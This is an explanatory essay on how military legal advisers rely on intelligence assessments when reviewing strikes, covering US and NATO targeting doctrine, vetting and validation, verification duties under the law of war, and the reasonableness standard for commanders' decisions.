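# Military lawyers' deference to intelligence assessments in targeting decisions

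## What does a military lawyer do before a strike?

A military legal adviser is a lawyer, usually in uniform, who advises a commander on the law of war, the part of international law that governs how armed forces fight. US forces call such a lawyer a judge advocate, or JAG. Before many planned strikes, the adviser conducts a legal review to check whether attacking the proposed target would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when and how a force may fight). By convention, the adviser answers the legal questions and takes the facts about the target from intelligence staff. An adviser who accepts those facts without examining the grounds for them is deferring to the intelligence. If intelligence staff have misidentified a building, the strike can hit the wrong building even when the legal opinion is sound.

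### One target, from analyst to commander

In an invented example, a two-storey former furniture store stands at the edge of an enemy-held town. An intelligence analyst has satellite images of aerials on its roof and of vehicles that arrive after dark, along with a few intercepted radio calls that seem to come from the same block. The analyst concludes that an enemy brigade is using the building as its command post. That conclusion is an intelligence assessment, a judgment about what a person, object or place is, drawn from collected information. The images show only aerials and vehicles, and the analyst infers the building's use from them and the radio calls. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* states that a target's function, unlike its appearance, is usually impossible to observe directly, and that working it out can involve speculation.

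The assessment goes into the target packet, the file sent to the reviewers and the commander. Targeteers, the specialists who analyse targets and match weapons to them, add coordinates, a proposed bomb and a collateral damage estimate. This estimate is a structured forecast of the harm the bomb would do to nearby civilians and civilian objects. An apartment block stands sixty metres away, and the estimate is that up to two civilians may die.

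The legal adviser then reads the packet and reasons that a building that the enemy uses as a command post is a lawful target, and that two expected civilian deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying a brigade's headquarters. A smaller bomb would do less damage to the apartments, so the adviser asks the planners whether it would also destroy the headquarters. They answer that it would not, and the adviser tells the commander that the strike would be lawful. The commander, who has also heard from the intelligence and operations staff, approves it.

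The adviser's opinion was that the strike would be lawful if the building is what the analyst thinks it is. In a quick briefing that condition can easily be lost, and the commander hears only that the lawyer has no objection. If the brigade staff left nine days ago and the owner of the store has moved back in, the bomb will hit a furniture store even though the adviser made no mistake of law.

### The targeting cycle

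This example is based on the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the common targeting doctrine of the US armed forces. Doctrine is official guidance that commanders follow unless exceptional circumstances call for something else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* (March 2025) lists the current edition as accessible only with a military access card, so outsiders work from the 2018 text.

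The cycle has six phases. In the first, the commander sets objectives and gives guidance on which kinds of target matter most. In the second, target development, analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems, pick out the parts that matter (here, the brigade's command network) and build a packet on each candidate. This phase also includes target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the intelligence behind a target, and target validation, a check against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the third phase, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the collateral damage. In the fourth, the commander approves, amends or rejects a ranked list of targets, and the staff assign forces to them. In the fifth, units plan and carry out the strikes. In the sixth, the staff assess the results, which feed back into the first phase. Staff often work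 on several phases at once.

None of the six belongs to the lawyer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the staff judge advocate, the senior lawyer on a commander's staff, to be immediately available throughout and advise consulting that officer early. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-84, Legal Support* (2020) describes in more detail the work inside an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and runs an air campaign. In the division that plans the coming days' attacks, judge advocates review the proposed targets, weapons and tactics, and one of them may sit on the board that coordinates targets across the force. In the division that runs the current day's flying, they advise on targets that have just appeared. They check that an officer with the right authority has approved the strike and consider how positively the force has identified the target, including whether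 the target data are sufficient and accurate.

Those two divisions correspond roughly to two kinds of targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff know about in advance and have planned to strike. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up, or change, too late for the plan, normally within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force warns against assuming that deliberate means fixed and dynamic means moving. The furniture store can't move, but it would be a dynamic target if a drone crew saw officers carrying radios into it this afternoon and the commander wanted it hit by evening. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence in both cases, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target at the time of the strike.

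Lawyers can have much less time than this to review a strike. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel, mostly about US and Israeli air operations. In *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, published by the Lieber Institute in 2021, he describes a special operations headquarters in Baghdad that cleared many thousands of strikes against Islamic State. Everyone whose approval the commander needed, including lawyers, held a table tennis paddle with a green side and a red side. The commander authorised the strike when all the paddles showed green, which an official who worked there said sometimes took seconds. Jones reports that about 85% of targets in the US-led campaign against Islamic State since 2014 had been dynamic, so the unhurried review of a packet was the exception in that war.

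A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data, then recommends or ranks targets for a human to decide on. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed targeting automation as decision-support technology and cautioned staff against relying on it for targeting expertise.

### Three legal tests, and the facts they run on

Whatever the pace, the adviser applies the same three tests. They go by the names of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

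Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at enemy fighters, at civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. To be a military objective, an object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a furniture store can qualify only by its location, use or intended use. In a similar example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, civilian premises become a military objective when an enemy turns them into a command centre, and may stop being one if the enemy's forces then abandon the building.

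Some disputes under this heading are purely legal, and the adviser is the expert on them. The United States, for instance, counts an object's contribution to the enemy's ability to sustain the war as well as to fight it, although the treaty definition does not mention war-sustaining objects. An adviser reviewing a strike on an oil refinery has to know this. The law is easy for the building in the example, but the answer depends on who is inside it this week, which legal training does not help the adviser determine.

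The lawyer next considers proportionality. An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for this comparison. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike by casualty numbers alone, and strikes whose expected collateral damage passes set thresholds go up to the secretary of defense or the president. The lawyer relies on other people for both estimates. Collateral damage specialists supply the figure of two expected deaths, which will be too low if nobody has noticed that a clinic has opened on the ground floor of the apartment block. The expected advantage is the enemy's loss of a headquarters, so it depends on the analyst's assessment that the target is one.

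The third test is whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. To limit harm, a planner might choose a different weapon or time of attack. Attackers must warn civilians before a bombardment unless they need surprise. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful, which in practice requires someone to keep watching the target.

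A single wrong entry in the packet can therefore make all three answers wrong. If the command post has gone, the building fails the test of distinction, no military advantage justifies the two deaths, and the careful choice of bomb only reduces the harm from an unjustified attack. An error about the neighbours, such as the unnoticed clinic, has a more limited effect. The building remains a lawful target, but the proportionality judgment rests on a wrong estimate of civilian deaths, and the planners may have chosen the wrong weapon or time of day.

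### Advice without a veto

The commander, not the adviser, approves or forbids a strike. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, a primer by four former senior figures in US military law, give the usual formula, "JAGs advise; commanders decide". They add that commanders choose among lawful options and answer for their decisions whatever the lawyer told them. The U.S. Army's *Legal Support to Operations* (2023) likewise makes commanders at every level responsible for ensuring that their soldiers follow the law of armed conflict (also called the law of war).

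US law bars Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with a judge advocate's ability to give a commander independent legal advice. According to the U.S. Air Force, the senior lawyer in a command may also speak directly to their counterpart at the headquarters above, so a worried adviser can raise concerns there. Neither rule obliges the commander to follow the lawyer's advice. Jones's article for the Lieber Institute describes a case from Afghanistan in which an adviser made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles were carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting.

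Lawyers often have more influence than the formula suggests. Commanders asked the lawyers Jones interviewed yes-or-no questions such as "can we go ahead?", as if they needed the lawyer's permission. Philip Breedlove, a retired US general who once commanded NATO's forces in Europe, has described how a commander in combat will turn to look at the JAG, whose opinion then either enables the commander or suggests caution. Baker and colleagues quote this remark with approval. One lawyer told Jones of feeling "more like a chaplain than a lawyer", because commanders came for moral absolution as well as legal advice. But lawyers whose advice was unwelcome were often told to stay in their lane.

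This informal authority makes the division of labour riskier than the formal roles suggest. A commander who treats the lawyer's approval as permission may also treat it as a second opinion on the target, even though the lawyer has added nothing to the analyst's assessment.

### How lawyers got into the room

Armies have had lawyers for centuries. George Washington appointed the first American judge advocate 26 days after taking command in 1775. For most of the time since, military lawyers had little role in choosing targets. Howard Brundage, an Army judge advocate in the Second World War, remembered his branch as "part of the overhead", far removed from the man who pulled the trigger. In Vietnam, according to Jones's history in the Lieber Institute article, legal advisers were locked out of the control rooms where officers made targeting decisions.

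In 1968 US troops massacred more than 300 civilians at My Lai, and the Army's investigation listed poor training in the law of war among the causes. The Defense Department then set up a law-of-war programme, which brought lawyers into the instruction of troops and the drafting of rules of engagement. Its early advocates also wanted to answer the many veterans who blamed the law for restricting them in Vietnam. Military lawyers argued that many of those limits had been political. In the following decades, they often told commanders that the law allowed something the commanders had assumed was illegal.

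Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level", but defines neither phrase. It does not require a lawyer to review every strike. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the rule as customary law, binding on all states' armed forces.

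Lawyers first took part systematically in air targeting during the Gulf War of 1990–91, when they reviewed the planned targets in Iraq from Central Command's headquarters in Tampa and from bunkers in Riyadh. Their position was still insecure. A prominent air force planner had one of them removed from the targeting cell over a personality clash. Jones notes that states including Israel, Britain, Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands now regularly consult legal advisers on strikes.

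The United States has about 5,000 military lawyers on active duty, according to Baker and colleagues, and only some of them work on targeting. Ioanes (2026) reports in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* that the government has recently used roughly 600 others as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys. The senior legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is leaving nearly a year early, the latest of several such departures, Rutledge (2026) reports in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*.

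The US ran much of its air war in Iraq and Afghanistan from the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, where lawyers worked around the clock. The base moved their sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so that an adviser would always be a few minutes away at most. One lawyer told Jones of advising on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. Advisers at the centre also have more access to classified material than their predecessors in Vietnam had, so an adviser with doubts about a packet can often ask to see more of the intelligence behind it.

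## Who settles the facts under military doctrine, and when may the lawyer question them?

Under US doctrine, a proposed target goes through two checks, and lawyers take part in only the second. In target vetting, intelligence agencies check the accuracy of the intelligence behind the target. In target validation, operations staff and lawyers check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Other people have usually settled what the target is by the time the legal adviser makes a recommendation. A commander may skip vetting, so sometimes nobody outside the command has checked what the target is.

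### How the intelligence agencies vet a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes both checks step by step. When the document became public, Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted its warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

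Any command, service or agency may nominate a target. The force running the operation then fills out the target packet, and reviewers inside that force check that it meets the required standard. If it falls short, they send it back with their reasons. If the packet passes, the proposed target becomes a "candidate target", and the command asks the national intelligence agencies to vet it.

The standard list has four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). They examine nine parts of the packet, including the target's location, its function, its importance to the enemy's wider system and the sources behind the assessment. Each agency then votes on whether the packet describes the target accurately, using only its own kind of intelligence.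 It can concur, concur with comments, refuse to concur and say why, or abstain.

In the earlier furniture store example, the imagery agency might concur because the aerials and the vehicles are plainly there. The National Security Agency might refuse to concur because it traces the radio calls to the next street. The CIA might abstain because it has no source in the town. An agency abstains when it has no expertise on that kind of target, or no intelligence of its own to test the claim against, so an abstention adds no support to the analyst's assessment. A lawyer learns far more from reading these votes than from hearing only that the target was vetted.

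In their instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the agencies to leave any worries about attacking the target for validation and keep them out of their votes. An imagery analyst who notices a school next to the target should therefore still concur if the description of the target is right, and raise the school separately. This is the most explicit statement of the division of labour, but the instruction's rules on validation contain no matching sentence telling lawyers to leave accuracy alone.

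Vetting normally takes ten working days, for about twenty targets at a time. A command can ask for answers within 48 hours or sooner, but it must explain the urgency, and citing "operational necessity" isn't enough by itself. That pace suits a slow campaign. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, expect that targets in an industrial war might number in the hundreds per day, and they mention a European general who hopes to identify 3,000 daily. At twenty per session, vetting 3,000 targets would take 150 sessions.

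The Joint Chiefs of Staff have differed on how much vetting matters. Their 2016 instruction said its importance "cannot be overstated", though a commander could skip it and accept a higher operational risk. Two years later, *Joint Publication 3-60* called vetting optional and advised against it for every target, because the agencies could not cope and would have less time for the risky ones. The commander is supposed to request it for targets that seem to carry a high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both civilians and the military. The agencies' answers are meant to clarify the uncertainty and do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The commander still carries the whole risk of being wrong.

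The 2018 approach sensibly rations analysts' time, but it depends on staff knowing which targets they are likely to have got wrong. Staff who have confidently misidentified a building see no special risk of mischaracterisation, so they have little reason to ask for a second look. An adviser who receives a packet for validation therefore can't assume that the agencies have seen it.

### The lawyer's place in validation

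The commander of the joint force must validate a candidate before it officially becomes a target, but can delegate this job to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. Under the 2016 instruction, the legal adviser recommends whether the candidate is valid under the law of war and proposes any restrictions on attacking it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call validation an operations and legal function but let each command decide which part of the staff runs it. Some commands give it to the intelligence directorate, which also arranges vetting. In those commands, the lawyer may be one of the few people at the validation stage who did not help produce the assessment.

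The staff validate a target twice, first for planning, which allows them to include it in a war plan, and later for engagement, which makes it available to strike. The steps are separate so that a temporary problem, such as refugees camping beside an airfield, does not keep the airfield out of the plan. Months or years may pass between the two validations, so the adviser at the later stage may be working from an old description written for the plan.

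To guard against stale facts, the instruction has each command set a limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the list, and the staff should have it vetted and validated again before putting it back. Within the limit, they should repeat the vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what the target does. The limit removes targets with neglected files, but it does not catch a recent move that no sensor recorded. Suppose a command accepts intelligence up to thirty days old. The brigade left the furniture store nine days ago and nobody saw it go, so the packet is still current and the store stays on the list.

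*Joint Publication 3-60* divides duties the same way. The intelligence directorate develops and documents targets, coordinates vetting and decides what to collect intelligence on next. It also maintains the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. The staff judge advocate advises on the law and the rules of engagement, reviews whether the selection of targets complies with the law, and points out problems such as environmental harm. An adviser who checks a building against the no-strike list is therefore also relying on the intelligence directorate to know whether the building is protected. If the directorate has never recorded that a building is a school, the adviser cannot discover the mistake by checking the list.

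One provision gives the lawyer a basis for questioning the intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff regard a target as fully developed only when there is enough intelligence to support the "operational and legal requirements" for acting against it. They do not say who judges whether the intelligence is enough for the legal requirements. An analyst can say how strong the evidence is, but a lawyer is better placed to say what the law requires it to establish. On that reading, a lawyer who objects that a target packet does not yet show who is using a building is giving legal advice, not doing the analyst's job.

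Dynamic targeting compresses the same sequence into hours or minutes. The staff find a possible target, fix its identity and position, track it, choose how to attack it, strike and assess the result. Identification is part of the fixing step, while validation, which includes the check on the law of war, comes later, at the start of the step in which the staff choose the attack. The steps can overlap, so an adviser may be watching the live video while analysts are still arguing about what it shows. The Joint Chiefs define identification here as based on characteristics such as appearance and electronic signals, so a drone crew can correctly identify the two-storey building with the aerials and still be mistaken about whether a brigade works in it.

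### NATO expects the lawyer to ask for intelligence

NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2021), the alliance's doctrine for joint targeting, uses a similar six-phase cycle. In the second phase, target development, a Target Validation Board checks the targets, and the operations staff lead the phase's output. NATO's description of the phase includes no separate vote by intelligence agencies. But lawyers are involved earlier than under the US instruction. Targeteers consult them while developing the targets, and the core targeting staff includes a legal adviser alongside intelligence and operations officers.

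NATO also tells commanders that legal advisers "can be expected to make specific requests for intelligence and assessments" to do their job. This makes a request for the latest images an ordinary part of the process, which matters in a headquarters where intelligence officers might take a lawyer's question as an accusation. NATO does not require advisers to make such requests, and does not say how quickly the intelligence staff must answer or what happens to the target in the meantime.

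Member states add their own rules. Britain issues a Targeting and Effects Directive which, as Tollast and colleagues describe it, defines the permitted targets and sets out who may take which decisions. Ministers and senior officials make the most sensitive decisions. When an attack puts civilians at risk, the staff must quantify and reduce the risk, and then a person with the right authority must accept it. A legal adviser can use these rules to check that the right person has accepted the risk, but not to establish whether the targeted building is a headquarters.

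### When the lawyer weighs the data

In US doctrine, the Air Force most plainly gives lawyers a role in assessing facts. For attacks on dynamic targets, it has the judge advocate consider the factors affecting positive identification, including "the sufficiency and accuracy of target data". Sufficiency could be a legal question about whether there is enough evidence to meet a standard, but accuracy is harder to read that way, because a lawyer can only assess it by looking at where the data came from.

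The Air Force does not repeat the phrase for planned targets, which judge advocates review for compliance with law and policy. The most likely explanation is that a planned target has had time to go through vetting, while a dynamic target that appeared an hour ago has not. The lawyer advising on the dynamic target is one of the few people left who can question the identification, even though that lawyer may have only minutes to examine the data and the adviser on a planned strike may have days.

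The Air Force does not specify how far an adviser should go in "considering" accuracy. On a modest reading, the lawyer would ask the analyst whether the coordinates match the building in the video and when someone last confirmed the building's use. On a more demanding reading, the lawyer would assess the evidence independently and advise against the strike if the evidence seemed weak. Joint doctrine overrides a service's doctrine where the two conflict, but they do not conflict here, because the Joint Chiefs do not forbid lawyers to examine the data.

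The same document gives lawyers a larger role in assessing the facts after someone reports a possible violation of the law of war. Judge advocates then review all the available information and help the commander decide whether the report is credible. Weighing evidence is therefore already part of an Air Force lawyer's job, though there is normally more time to do it after a strike than before one.

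Tony Montgomery gave a broader account of the lawyer's role before a strike. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, he was deputy staff judge advocate at US European Command and the legal member of the group that reviewed every fixed target. In *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, he wrote that legal advisers help to ensure that a decision to attack rests on "known facts or reasonable assumptions". He added that the assumptions usually come to light only after someone has sifted through the facts. They might concern the weather, the weapon's effect, the enemy's reaction or whether people will be there.

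A lawyer with no training in imagery can use Montgomery's method to separate facts from assumptions and ask what supports each one. In the furniture store packet, it is a fact that vehicles arrive after dark. It is an assumption that they carry brigade staff, and another that the staff who used the building last week are using it tonight. Under this method, the lawyer speaks up when an assumption goes beyond what a reasonable person would accept. Montgomery wrote that a commander must be reasonable in uncovering facts but need not be clairvoyant.

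Montgomery was describing how he understood his own job, so his account shows what an experienced adviser thought proper but does not bind anyone else. He also accepted the conventional limit on the lawyer's power, writing that legal advisers neither approve nor disapprove targets. An adviser can expose an unreasonable assumption, but the commander can still go ahead.

### Professional conduct rules

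Military lawyers are also bound by professional rules. The US armed services have based their own binding rules on the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, published by the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation. The rule on competence requires a lawyer to be thorough, and its official comment says competent work includes looking into the facts as well as the law. The rule on advice requires independent judgment and candour, even when the client won't like the advice.

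Under another comment, however, a lawyer ordinarily has no duty to start an investigation into a client's affairs. The two comments can be reconciled for targeting. When a commander asks about a strike, the adviser should look into the facts the answer depends on, such as who uses the building and how recently anyone checked. The adviser need not audit the intelligence directorate's general reliability.

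An Army lawyer advising a command normally represents the Army, acting through its authorised officials, rather than the commander personally. Questioning the packet can therefore serve the client even when it irritates the officer who has to answer.

The American Bar Association went further in *Formal Opinion 491* (2020). If the facts a lawyer already knows show a high probability that a client is using the lawyer to commit a crime or fraud, the lawyer must inquire further. A lawyer who deliberately avoids finding out may count as having known. The opinion arose from concern about money laundering, where a lawyer might set up a company for a client without asking where the money came from.

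The opinion is advisory and does not bind the armed services. The condition that triggers its duty to inquire also fits the usual targeting error poorly. When an analyst mistakes a furniture store for a headquarters, the analyst, the commander and the lawyer all honestly believe the attack is lawful, and nobody is using the lawyer to commit a crime. The duty would apply much more clearly if the packet contained strong signs that a commander meant to attack people known to be civilians. For honest mistakes, the opinion is more useful for its reminder that the ordinary duties of competence and diligence may call for questions even when the lawyer has no reason to suspect a crime.

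### What an adviser in doubt can do

Suppose the lawyer reviewing the furniture store notices that the newest image is eleven days old. The obvious step is to ask the analyst, who may have a newer report that never reached the packet or may be able to explain why an image that old is good enough for a headquarters of this kind. The lawyer can also ask whether the agencies vetted the target and how each one voted. NATO doctrine explicitly supports such questions, and Air Force doctrine supports them for dynamic targets.

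If the answer doesn't exist yet, the legal adviser cannot order its collection but can ask the staff to collect it. In US forces, the intelligence directorate manages the priorities for collection, and NATO's targeting staff, which includes the legal adviser, can recommend what to collect. The request competes with others, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that demand for collection has generally exceeded supply. It helps if the adviser can say exactly which fact is missing and why the legal answer depends on it. A collection manager might be able to use a sensor to answer "Is anyone from the brigade still going in?" in an evening, but has nothing to work with if the adviser asks "Are we sure about this one?"

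Conditional advice is often quicker. The lawyer might tell the commander that the strike is lawful if drone footage shows officers entering the building shortly beforehand, and that the staff should come back for fresh advice if it doesn't. This keeps the commander, who makes the decision, aware of the condition. Under US doctrine, some conditions go on a formal restricted target list. For each restriction, the staff must record what it forbids, why, who imposed it, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

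According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, every target on that list is still a valid military target, even if the restriction forbids attacking it at all. The list is therefore the right tool if the adviser worries that the families next door are home at night. But if the doubt is whether the building is a headquarters at all, listing it would mean accepting that it is a valid target, so the adviser should instead recommend against validating it until the intelligence staff have resolved the doubt.

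An adviser whose advice is rejected can still put it in writing. NATO considers it imperative to keep formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially during target development and at the commander's decision. The US instruction requires staff to record the results of vetting and validation in the target database. Those results can show that a target passed without showing that a lawyer objected, so an adviser who wants to preserve the reasons for an objection should add them to the packet, which has room for legal information. A written objection may also make a commander reconsider, since any later investigators could read it.

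Finally, the adviser can consult the lawyers of the command above. The U.S. Air Force also lets a command's senior lawyer go directly to the Judge Advocate General, its most senior uniformed lawyer. The higher lawyer cannot forbid the strike either, but can advise a commander who outranks the one ordering it. This works for a planned attack, but a strike on a dynamic target may happen before the adviser can reach anyone.

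### Permission without a general duty

Together, these texts permit a legal adviser to question the facts, and none forbids it. NATO doctrine goes furthest in treating such questions as normal. Air Force doctrine comes closest to requiring them, but only for dynamic targets and with the loose word "considers". US joint doctrine gives the lawyer no general duty to check an intelligence assessment. The professional rules require some attention to the facts, but they were written for all lawyers and don't specify how much is enough in a targeting cell.

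Doctrine can still discourage lawyers from challenging an intelligence assessment without prohibiting it. An adviser who receives a target packet near the end of the process, after several agencies have agreed to it, needs some confidence to question it. The names of the functions add to the pressure, because an intelligence officer can reply that accuracy is a matter for vetting and that vetting is over.

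The more serious gaps concern what happens after the adviser has asked. The joint publication and NATO's paragraph on the legal adviser's role do not specify how doubtful a fact must be before the adviser should object, or whether a strike should wait while a request for intelligence is outstanding. The US instruction also does not ensure that the adviser sees the warning signs in the vetting file. When an agency fails to vote on a target in time, the staff must log the vote as missing, not as an abstention, and brief the commander or the officer validating the target, but the instruction does not require them to tell the lawyer.

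## What does the law of war require to be verified, and by whom?

Treaty law makes checking the target a legal duty, although military doctrine does not settle how much doubt about a fact should delay a strike. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also provides for legal advisers, places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Before attacking, they must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. The same duty covers checking that the target has no special protection, as a hospital has, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack.

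According to Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), the United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts most of its targeting provisions as customary law, though at that time it rejected the Protocol's rules on doubt.

### Everything feasible

Quéguiner (2006), writing as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that the duty to verify a target is one of effort, not result. A force that checks diligently and is still wrong has not breached it. Attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to get the most reliable information they can. A commander may attack only once convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction itself.

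The word "feasible" limits how much verification the law requires. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given all the military and humanitarian circumstances at the time. An army doesn't have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but it must use what it has. If a drone with two hours of fuel left is circling ten kilometres from the furniture store, sending it to see who goes in and out is feasible. If the only drone is protecting a platoon under fire, the commander can reasonably leave it there, and then has to decide whether the evidence already available is good enough.

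The word "everything," however, makes the duty to verify more demanding. A staff that looks at one new image but skips a ten-minute call to the unit watching the road has not done everything feasible.

The duty also continues after the staff have approved a plan. Quéguiner writes that if time passes before the attack, the attacker must update the information in case the target's nature has changed, and must also check the surroundings. For targets that appear suddenly, he accepts a faster analysis against criteria set in advance, provided it still allows practical precautions.

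Quéguiner's main example is the US hunt for Iraqi leaders in 2003. US forces relied partly on intercepts that located satellite phones, which their owners might have handed to someone else. Citing a Human Rights Watch investigation, Quéguiner reports that the United States admitted attacking without firm knowledge of who the targets were. He argues that an attack aimed at a particular person requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function, a stricter test than most military lawyers would accept.

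The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol addresses reliance on intelligence most directly. It accepts that planners and commanders depend on what others tell them and cannot know every target personally. But it says even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information and, where necessary, to send out another reconnaissance mission. Their evaluation of what they receive must include "a serious check of its accuracy". The commentary is influential but does not bind states. If it is right, anyone who owes this duty must do more than repeat the analyst's conclusion.

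### When doubt remains

Two further articles apply when doubt remains after verification. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is presumed not to be contributing to military action. The furniture store is normally civilian, so the attacker needs evidence of military use.

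Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its presumption. Some delegates who drafted the treaty in the 1970s wanted a presumption that a soldier could apply more easily. The delegates rejected a proposal by Belgium and Britain to presume that someone was a civilian until there were "reasonable grounds" to think they were about to commit a hostile act. They also debated an exception for buildings near the front line, because some feared the presumption would endanger troops. After reviewing these debates, Schmitt and Schauss conclude that the delegates left the threshold open.

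States have since narrowed the presumptions. Under Britain's military manual, a person is presumed to be a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Britain and France declared that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the force or preserve its military situation. Under a manual on air and missile warfare written by international experts, the test is instead whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back.

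The commentary's "slight doubt" and Britain's "substantial doubt" can be compatible because they can apply to different decisions, the first to whether to check a target again and the second to whether to attack it. Slight doubt is a reason to check again while that is still feasible. After that, a commander may be able to attack lawfully with some doubt remaining, since armies do not wait for complete certainty. A legal adviser can therefore ask for another check without claiming that the strike would be unlawful on the present evidence.

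### The American change of July 2023

The US Department of Defense long denied that customary law contained either presumption. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, reports that the 2015 edition of the department's *Law of War Manual* said so explicitly. Another Articles of War post notes that the 2016 edition kept that position. The manual still forbade attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative ideas about a target's status.

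In July 2023, the Department of Defense reversed its position and said that commanders and other decision-makers "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The new passage, quoted in Articles of War, makes this presumption the starting point for good-faith military judgment. The department also announced a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets, with examples. It added that the law does not stop commanders from acting at "the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments, even in high-intensity wars.

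Commentators disagree about how much the presumption of civilian status changed US practice. Michael Meier, a contributor to the series, argued that the presumption already reflected that practice, and Articles of War also published a reply to him. In an earlier part of that reply, a former military adviser objected that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status in case of doubt but cannot say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The adviser added that every practitioner they had spoken to disliked the change.

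That complaint is valid, but it also applies to the old text. A lawyer advising in 2022 also had to know when evidence stopped being speculative, without a number to go by. The new text mainly changes the starting point. If a packet contains no evidence about who uses a building, the adviser can now cite the manual to say that the building is civilian for targeting purposes. The department does not appear to have announced a later revision of the passage.

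### Judging the decision by what people knew

A strict duty to verify would be unworkable if courts judged commanders with hindsight. The usual authority against doing so is the case of General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded German forces retreating through northern Norway in 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue, so he ordered his men to evacuate the population and destroy houses and anything else that could shelter the enemy, but the pursuit never came. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him on others. It found that he could honestly have concluded, from the conditions as they appeared to him, that urgent military necessity required the destruction.

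Later treaty law has made scorched-earth tactics much harder to justify, but the Rendulic rule has lasted: a commander's decision must be judged on the situation as it appeared at the time. The US manual cites the wider trial to support its good-faith standard. In a discussion of proportionality, Articles of War's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) interprets that standard as allowing commanders to act on whatever intelligence they have when they attack, even if time or resources are short.

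States attached similar declarations to the Protocol, but their wording differs in a way that matters for targeting. Austria treats the information "actually available" to the commander as decisive, while Britain refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available". Suppose the intelligence office has an unread report that the brigade has left the furniture store, and the commander could have obtained it with one telephone call. The commander did not actually have the report, but under the British wording is responsible for not making the call.

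*Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities* (Corn, 2018) gives the fullest defence of judging decisions this way. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired US Army officer, objects to condemning an attack mainly because of how many civilians it killed. He argues that this would punish careful commanders who were unlucky, excuse careless ones who were lucky, and encourage enemies to keep civilians close to their weapons. One example is the bombing of an Iraqi bunker that was also sheltering civilians. More than two hundred people died, but he thinks the commanders had reasonably judged it a valid target.

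Corn argues persuasively that casualties alone do not show that an attack was illegal. But his argument does not excuse a commander who could have checked and did not, because Corn also judges decisions by the information that was reasonably available.

### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

The judges in Rendulic used the word "honestly", and the case can be read to mean that sincere belief is enough. Older US naval guidance likewise told combatants to make an "honest determination" of whether a civilian could lawfully be attacked. If sincerity is enough, a commander who truly believed that the furniture store was a headquarters would have complied with the law, however weak the grounds for that belief.

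The Nuremberg tribunal expected a commander to weigh all the factors and existing possibilities, so belief alone was not enough. Corn calls reasonableness the touchstone of targeting law and measures it objectively, by asking what a reasonable person would have decided in the same circumstances. Under this test, a mistake excuses an attacker only if a reasonable commander with access to the same information could have made it.

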